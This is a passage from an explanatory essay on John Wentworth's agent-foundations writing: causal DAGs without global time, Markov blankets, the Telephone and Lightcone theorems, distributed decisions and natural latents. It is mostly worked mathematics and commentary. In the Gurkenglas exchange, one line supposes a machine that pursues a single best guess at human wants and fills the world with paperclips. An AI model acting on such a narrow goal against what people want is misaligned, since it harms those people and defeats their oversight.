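Alex Mennen compared the post to special relativity, in which time is also only partially ordered. In Mennen's version, each processor follows its own path through space and time, and the processors send signals from points too far apart for light to travel between them. The database follows an unknown path, broadcasts its contents and updates them when instructions reach it. Mennen expected the possible outcomes to match those of parallel computing, and concluded that intuitions about time consistent with relativity should also work for computation. Lamport had used the same comparison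 in 1978.

Mennen's picture also fits the arrival-time model, because the database has its own order for the signals that reach it. It explains less well why that order varies. In a real server, the uncertainty comes mainly from queues and scheduling, which cause delays much longer than the time light takes to cross the building.

Nesov replied that physical time could be an example of logical time. If the open sets are regions that nothing can leave once inside, such as everything a flash of light could ever reach, the specialization order matches the order of physical time. Martin shows in *A domain of spacetime intervals in general relativity* that a large class of well-behaved spacetimes can be rebuilt from a suitable list of events and which of them can affect which. This result supports Nesov's link between domains and physics, but it doesn't involve agents or decisions.

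Donald Hobson objected that the model fails if there are closed timelike curves, paths through spacetime that lead back into their own past. An event could then help to cause itself, and a DAG can't contain such a loop. Hobson mentioned a more general approach that combines inputs and outputs as "aputs" and treats the laws of causality as limits on which combinations can occur. Borrill (2026) makes a similar complaint about Lamport in *Lamport's Arrow of Time*, citing quantum work on events with no definite causal order. Nobody has found a closed timelike curve, and neither objection gives a reason to expect loops in a brain, a company or a computer program. Hobson is right that Wentworth claims too much by calling the DAG "most general".

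### Gurkenglas and the single blanket

Gurkenglas asked about a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Its accounts and the payments between them form a graph, and some useful measures are the net flow of money across a boundary in that graph. The boundary for fees is easy to draw. But measuring how well the market moves money to smarter bettors would require a boundary around the smart accounts, and it isn't clear where to draw it. Gurkenglas suggested that both this problem and Wentworth's might need a generalized Markov blanket.

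Wentworth replied that an ordinary Markov blanket should be enough, and that the only difficulty in drawing the boundary is finding out which blanket to use. Gurkenglas answered that single best guesses have a bad record. Multiplying best guesses in the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilizations in the galaxy, makes the lack of signals from them look like a paradox. A machine that pursues one best guess at what people want might fill the world with paperclips. Gurkenglas expected a single best guess at a Markov blanket to go badly as well, and the exchange ended there.

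They may have been talking about different things. If there is a right blanket but we don't know which it is, we can assign probabilities to several ordinary blankets, and Wentworth needs no new concept. This is easy for money. If $100 moves from an account with a 20% chance of being smart to one with a 70% chance, the expected flow into smart accounts is 100 × (0.7 − 0.2), or $50. The calculation is the same if 20% and 70% are degrees of smartness and there is no sharp boundary to find.

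A set of variables is a Markov blanket only if it makes the inside independent of the outside, and averaging two blankets doesn't generally produce another. If agents have fuzzy boundaries, Gurkenglas's request for a more general concept is reasonable. Wentworth had already called the blanket "not-quite-right" in the post, and he later changed his view of boundaries for other reasons.

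## Later work on actions, boundaries and abstraction

"Against Time in Agent Models" is the first of eight posts in Wentworth's sequence *Basic Foundations for Agent Models*, though two of the posts that follow it are older. The sequence was supposed to lead to a theorem, which Thomas Kwa wrote out in 2022 with a $5,000 prize for a proof. The theorem would show that any system that steers far-away parts of the world into a small share of their possible states very probably contains a model of the world and a search process.

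In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Wentworth added that the steering has to be robust, and explained what would count as a solution. He defines a search process as a part that takes in a goal, returns a plan, and otherwise has almost no contact with the rest of the system. The claim is therefore about what is inside the system, so proving that it behaves as if it had a world model would not count as a solution.

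One commenter doubted that good agents need such separate parts. An agent could sample several guesses about the world, adjust its plan slightly to suit each one, and repeat. It would end up with the same plan as an agent with a world model, but nobody would find a world model stored in its memory. The commenter thought the most efficient version might still have to keep the two parts separate, and that a theorem proving this would be useful.

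### Effects that last

The theorem needs a definition of "far-away" and a better account of actions than the May 2022 post gave. If every arrow leaving the agent is an action, a person acts whenever a molecule in their hair bumps into the air. It's also unclear where the agent ends, since drivers often identify with the car. And someone could draw a boundary around a rock, call everything that crosses it an action, and conclude that the rock wants to do whatever it does.

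In *Optimization at a Distance*, Wentworth (2022) tried to solve all of this by counting only effects on distant things. Two chunks of the DAG are far apart if there are many layers between them. Someone planning a party, for example, acts now to affect an event many layers away. Wentworth suggested that these layers might be snapshots of the universe at successive moments, but added that there are usually many ways to draw the layers. The snapshots are therefore a convenience, even though they sound like the global timeline he had just rejected.

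He then applied his earlier result from *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), named after the whispering game. Call the original message $M_0$ and the later layers $M_1, M_2$ and so on, where each layer is a Markov blanket between what came before and what comes after. The information that $M_n$ holds about $M_0$ can only fall as $n$ grows. It can't fall below zero, so it must level off, and from then on each layer passes on nearly everything it has. Wentworth proved that a layer can pass on all of its information about $M_0$ only if that information is carried by a constraint of the form

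$$f(M_n) = g(M_{n+1}) \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

If a whispered message is "yes" or "no" and each person gets it wrong 10% of the time, it is right 90% of the time after one whisper but only 55% of the time after ten, little better than a coin toss. In a box of gas, collisions similarly scramble the details of the molecules' motion, but the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same.

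Information can also survive in an average. Wentworth's example starts with a piece of string. Someone cuts two new pieces to match it, throws the original away, cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. If each cut has an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, the average length after $n$ rounds has an error with variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\cdots+\tfrac1{2^n}\right) < \sigma^2.$$

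No single piece reliably preserves the original length, but the average changes less with every round.

A commenter on the theorem found the mathematics close to a tautology, summarizing it as the claim that you can't keep losing information forever, and that to predict $M_0$ you need only its probabilities given $M_n$. The commenter had no idea how to find the conserved quantities in a general system, and noted that the proof covers the case where information stops falling completely, though in reality it might keep falling ever more slowly. These are fair limits on the theorem as a practical tool, but Wentworth mainly needed it for a definition.

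On that definition, an agent's actions are whatever information from the agent survives over a long distance, and its observations are whatever information from far away survives to reach it. This excludes the molecules bumping into hair, except through summaries such as temperature. Moving the boundary from the driver's skin to the car's bodywork makes little difference, because the same information reaches distant things. Wentworth suggested that we could stop tying the boundary to one particular cut through the graph.

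He also answered an objection of his own. If an agent wants some distant outcome $X$, we can score each action $A$ by how much $X$ is worth on average when the agent takes it:

$$u'(A) = E[u(X)\mid do(A)]$$

So anything that optimizes far away also optimizes its own actions. Wentworth replied that the reverse isn't always true, since even a rock can be said to optimize its own actions. But he acknowledged that he hadn't yet shown that some systems optimize at a distance and others don't.

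Lasting influence is not enough to make something an agent. Leon Lang asked about a laser that beams the text of the Bible into space, where it may never hit anything, and got no answer. Another reader, aysja, imagined a person who presses buttons according to the state of a rock, so the rock affects distant things. Wentworth replied that he was giving only necessary conditions, and that a fuller account would require the optimization to survive changes in the environment.

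The commenter tailcalled raised a problem more closely related to time. Wentworth had compared an agent to a phased array, a group of small antennas whose signals add up to one strong beam. tailcalled objected that the comparison left out long paths from agent to environment, back to the agent, and out again. Wentworth agreed that the array should receive as well as transmit and thought the change would be easy. The old agent loop already includes this exchange. A DAG can include it by giving each round its own points, but Wentworth didn't work out what his definition of actions would then look like.

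### Decisions without a shared state

The antennas in a phased array are also far apart, and Wentworth took this up two weeks later in *Distributed Decisions* (2022), which cites "Against Time in Agent Models". He granted that a state-update model roughly fits a person, whose brain takes in new observations about every 100 milliseconds. It fits a company much worse, because a cashier deals with customers while a marketing editor changes an advertisement, and neither knows most of what the other knows.

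His main example is a group of friends trying to find a film for the evening. One checks Netflix while another searches a pile of DVDs, doesn't find it, and then checks Netflix too. A single person who checked Netflix twice would have forgotten something. But the friends share a goal without having a common state of knowledge, so the second check may be sensible, because checking again can be quicker than asking.

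What should each of them do? Let $w$ be a possible world, $y_i(w)$ the information that reaches decision $i$ in that world, and $a_i$ the rule that turns this information into an action. The expected value of the shared goal is

$$E[u]=\sum_w P(w)\,u\big(w,\,a_1(y_1(w)),\ldots,a_n(y_n(w))\big).$$

Now keep everyone else's rules fixed and consider what decision $i$ should do when its information is $y$. This choice affects only the worlds in which $y_i(w)=y$, so we can drop all the other terms. Dividing what remains by the probability of $y$ doesn't change which action is best, and it turns the sum into a conditional expectation:

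$$a_i(y)=\arg\max_a E_a[u\mid y_i=y]$$

Here $E_a$ is the expected value if decision $i$ takes action $a$. Each decision should therefore maximize expected value given its own inputs, without needing to update a central state first. This provides a rule for choosing actions that works on a DAG, which the May post lacked.

Wentworth gives no numbers, but some invented ones show how the rule works. Suppose the film is on Netflix with probability 1/2 and, independently, in Ben's DVD pile with probability 1/2. Watching it is worth 1 and buying it costs 0.3. Ana can see only Netflix, Ben can see only the pile, and only Ana can buy. If Netflix doesn't have the film, buying it gives 0.7, while hoping that Ben has it gives 0.5, so Ana should buy. The plan is worth

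$$\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(0.7)=0.85.$$

If they shared what they knew, Ana would buy only when both places lacked the film, which happens a quarter of the time. The value would rise to $\tfrac34(1)+\tfrac14(0.7)=0.925$. A text message from Ben is therefore worth sending if it costs less than 0.075.

Each person also needs to know how the others will act. If Ben could buy too, and both bought whenever their own source lacked the film, they would sometimes pay twice. The value would fall to 0.7, below the 0.75 they would get by never buying. The best joint plan has to follow the rule, but a group can follow the rule and still end up with a worse plan. Say two friends get 1 if they meet at the beach, 0.5 if they meet at the library, and nothing if they miss each other. If each expects the other at the library, both will go there.

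The derivation assumes that an action has no effect in worlds where the agent's information is different. Some puzzles in decision theory break this assumption, such as those in which a predictor rewards an agent according to what it would have done in another situation. Wentworth thought something like functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is used, would fix the problem, but he left it aside. Nesov had considered such cases in a comment on *Optimization at a Distance*, where he extended logical time to "logical space". In logical space, an agent includes its possible behavior in situations that never happen, and several of those possibilities can influence the same later event.

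Wentworth also tried to explain resources in this way. A cashier in New York needs to charge about 10 cents more if each item costs 10 cents more to make in a Shenzhen factory, but doesn't need to know the details of the factory. On this view, the small summaries that connect distant decisions are roughly the company's resources. Lang objected that a resource is normally something you can use up, whereas the Telephone Theorem is about information that lasts. Wentworth shared most of Lang's confusion and conceded that his posts hadn't established what makes a surviving summary an action instead of an observation, or over what kind of distance it has to survive.

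In the same thread, a reader asked whether alignment researchers should study the computer science of distributed systems or just use it as a mental picture. A commenter called Self-Embedded Agent gave a guarded yes. The commenter thought computer scientists had many models of concurrency, such as Petri nets and event structures, but not yet the correct theory, and that combining such a theory with decision theory would be very powerful. Wentworth agreed that powerful ideas probably remain undiscovered but thought most researchers needn't look for them. He said they should learn the core ideas, which they could also pick up from causal models or practical programming. He may have understated the value of the existing theory, since Fishburn's theorem closes the gap in his proof about the server.

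### The Lightcone Theorem and things that last

The Telephone Theorem holds only in the limit of infinite distance, which makes it awkward to apply to real systems. Wentworth's *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023) gives an exact result for finite distances. It uses a Gibbs sampler, an algorithm that draws examples from a probability model by repeatedly redrawing some of the variables, given the current values of their neighbors. The sampler starts with values $X^0$ drawn from the model and reaches values $X^T$ after $T$ steps, none of which redraws two neighbors at once. Any groups of variables in $X^T$ that are at least $2T$ links apart are independent, given $X^0$.

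This is because influence moves at most one link per step. Suppose the variables form a row and the sampler runs for three steps. No random draw made during the run can have affected both the first variable and the seventh, so anything they have in common must come from $X^0$. A commenter suggested this argument as a replacement for Wentworth's longer proof, and Wentworth thought it probably worked. But $X^0$ is as large as the system itself, and Wentworth wanted to discard nearly all of it while keeping the few facts that are relevant to distant variables, which is harder.

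Wentworth draws the sampler as a stack of layers, each containing the state of every variable, so the proof relies on a state-update model. This is consistent with the May 2022 post because the steps belong to the algorithm, and the variables it redraws can include events at many different times in the world. Still, it shows that a global state can be a useful mathematical tool even for someone who doesn't think the world has one.

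One reader of *The Lightcone Theorem* pointed out a problem that affects all of Wentworth's DAGs. Each point in a DAG happens once, but people and objects persist. If "Alice" is a point, she exists for only an instant. The modeller could copy the whole graph at every timestep, so that Alice tomorrow depends on Alice today and her neighbors, but people move, meet new neighbors and are born. It is also hard to say which later point is still Alice. If that point only has to be a human directly and largely caused by Alice, her newborn baby might qualify. The reader wondered about giving every variable an identity tag, but nobody replied.

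The objection is serious because a state-update model handles it easily. A program can keep a variable called "Alice" and change its value. With a DAG, we have to recover that continuity from a pattern of separate events, and Wentworth's posts don't explain how.

*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* (2025) describes the same difficulty in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a fixed rule. A glider, a small pattern that drifts diagonally across the grid, looks like an obvious object, but no fixed set of cells contains it. The post proposes learning probabilities over possible structures, so that seeing a dog at one moment makes it likely that the same dog will be there the next. The author had also tried adding variables that switch between structures but found this clunky, and was still asking readers for a better way to formalize the idea.

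### Boundaries around moving agents

Markov blankets also have trouble with agents that move. Abram Demski's *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) presents an argument by Sam Eisenstat about agents in a graph of physical events. A blanket is a fixed set of points in that graph, which works for an agent that sits still or moves along a known path. But if a cat runs left when it hears a noise and right when it doesn't, the points on the left are part of the cat in some cases and empty air in others, so no fixed set can contain all of the cat and nothing else. Waiting to see which way it runs doesn't help, because a blanket is a property of the whole probability model.

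The modeller could instead use a point that represents the cat wherever it goes. Demski answered that this requires already knowing what the cat is, and the blanket was supposed to help find the cat.

Wentworth replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. A blanket can be any variable that screens off the inside from the outside, not just a set of points in the graph. One example is the temperature and lighting at the cat's skin, wherever the skin is. Demski accepted this, marked the post "no longer endorsed", and later changed its title to add that the claim holds unless the blankets are non-causal.

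Wentworth then thought he should have conceded more. If we don't know where the agent will be, he argued, we presumably don't know which variable is the blanket either, so the simplest version of the idea is still missing something about the agent's location. Demski disagreed, because someone can know that skin temperature is part of the blanket without knowing where the skin is. His concern was instead that a blanket that is no longer a cut in a causal graph may not have arrows going in and out, and those arrows had made it possible to talk about an agent's inputs and outputs.

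The May 2022 post has this problem because it treats the boundary as a blanket in the DAG and so relies on those arrows. Wentworth's broader notion preserves the blanket, but then the graph alone no longer determines what counts as an observation or an action. In a conversation recorded in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, Demski said he didn't think any current framework would work, including Garrabrant's two, though he saw no reason why the right mathematics couldn't exist.

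Time is also a difficulty. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, trace the intuition behind blankets to networks without loops or time, whereas living things and their surroundings constantly affect each other. Two people who talked yesterday may share a memory that leaves no trace on their skin today, so a boundary at a single moment can't account for what they have in common. Wentworth's approach has an advantage here because his blankets can extend through time. In *The Telephone Theorem* he gives the example of a closed box, whose blanket consists of its walls for as long as it stays shut, plus its contents at the moments when someone closes and opens it.

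### Natural latents

Wentworth's broader notion of a blanket is half of the idea that he and David Lorell worked on next. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain what someone observes, such as the bias of a die. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two agents who make the same predictions must also have matching concepts. They call a latent $\Lambda$ natural over the observations $X_1,\ldots,X_n$ if it meets two conditions:

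$$P(X_1,\ldots,X_n\mid\Lambda)=\prod_i P(X_i\mid\Lambda), \qquad \Lambda=f_i(X_i)\ \text{for every } i$$

The first, mediation, means the observations are independent once we know $\Lambda$. The second, redundancy, means any single observation is enough to work out $\Lambda$. The temperature of a gas approximately meets both. We can work out the temperature from any large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, we can infer almost nothing more about the details of one chunk from those of another.

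Suppose Alice has a natural latent and Bob explains the same observations with another latent that also makes them independent. Bob's latent must contain all the information the observations share. Alice's latent can be recovered from any one of them, so it is part of that shared information, and Bob's latent must determine it. Alice can therefore always translate her concept into Bob's terms. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents guarantee this. With two observations, Bob could use either one as his latent, so Alice's latent has to be recoverable from each.

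The theorem allows for small errors. In *Natural Latents*, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process. The two batches nearly always agree unless the coin is almost fair. On average, knowing one batch's result leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Wentworth and Lorell also announced a proof that whenever a looser, noisy kind of natural latent exists, a strict one does too, but they later found a fatal flaw in it. The strict theorems may therefore cover fewer cases than they had hoped.

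This work has little to do with the argument against timelines. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the observations as separated in time or space, but the mathematics doesn't require it. One of their examples is a Markov chain, in which each state depends only on the one before, as in an ordinary state-update model. Alice and Bob are agents only in the sense that they make predictions, since in the theorem they don't choose actions or have goals.

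In *The Plan* (2025), his yearly account of his research, Wentworth still counts natural abstraction as a bottleneck to understanding embedded agency. He lists the Telephone Theorem and natural latents among the pieces already in place, but not the theorem about agent-like structure that was the goal of the 2022 sequence. By then he was mainly looking for a way to make further progress. He writes that natural latents may show which variables belong in a high-level description, but reveal little about the laws by which those variables change. One reader complained that the theory also lumps together particular objects and general concepts, such as one tree and the category "tree". Both gaps are related to the unanswered question about Alice, since following her through time requires knowing what makes her one object and how that object changes.

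Other researchers have continued to work on the question about agents. A February 2026 post on how much information an optimal policy contains about its environment linked to *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*.
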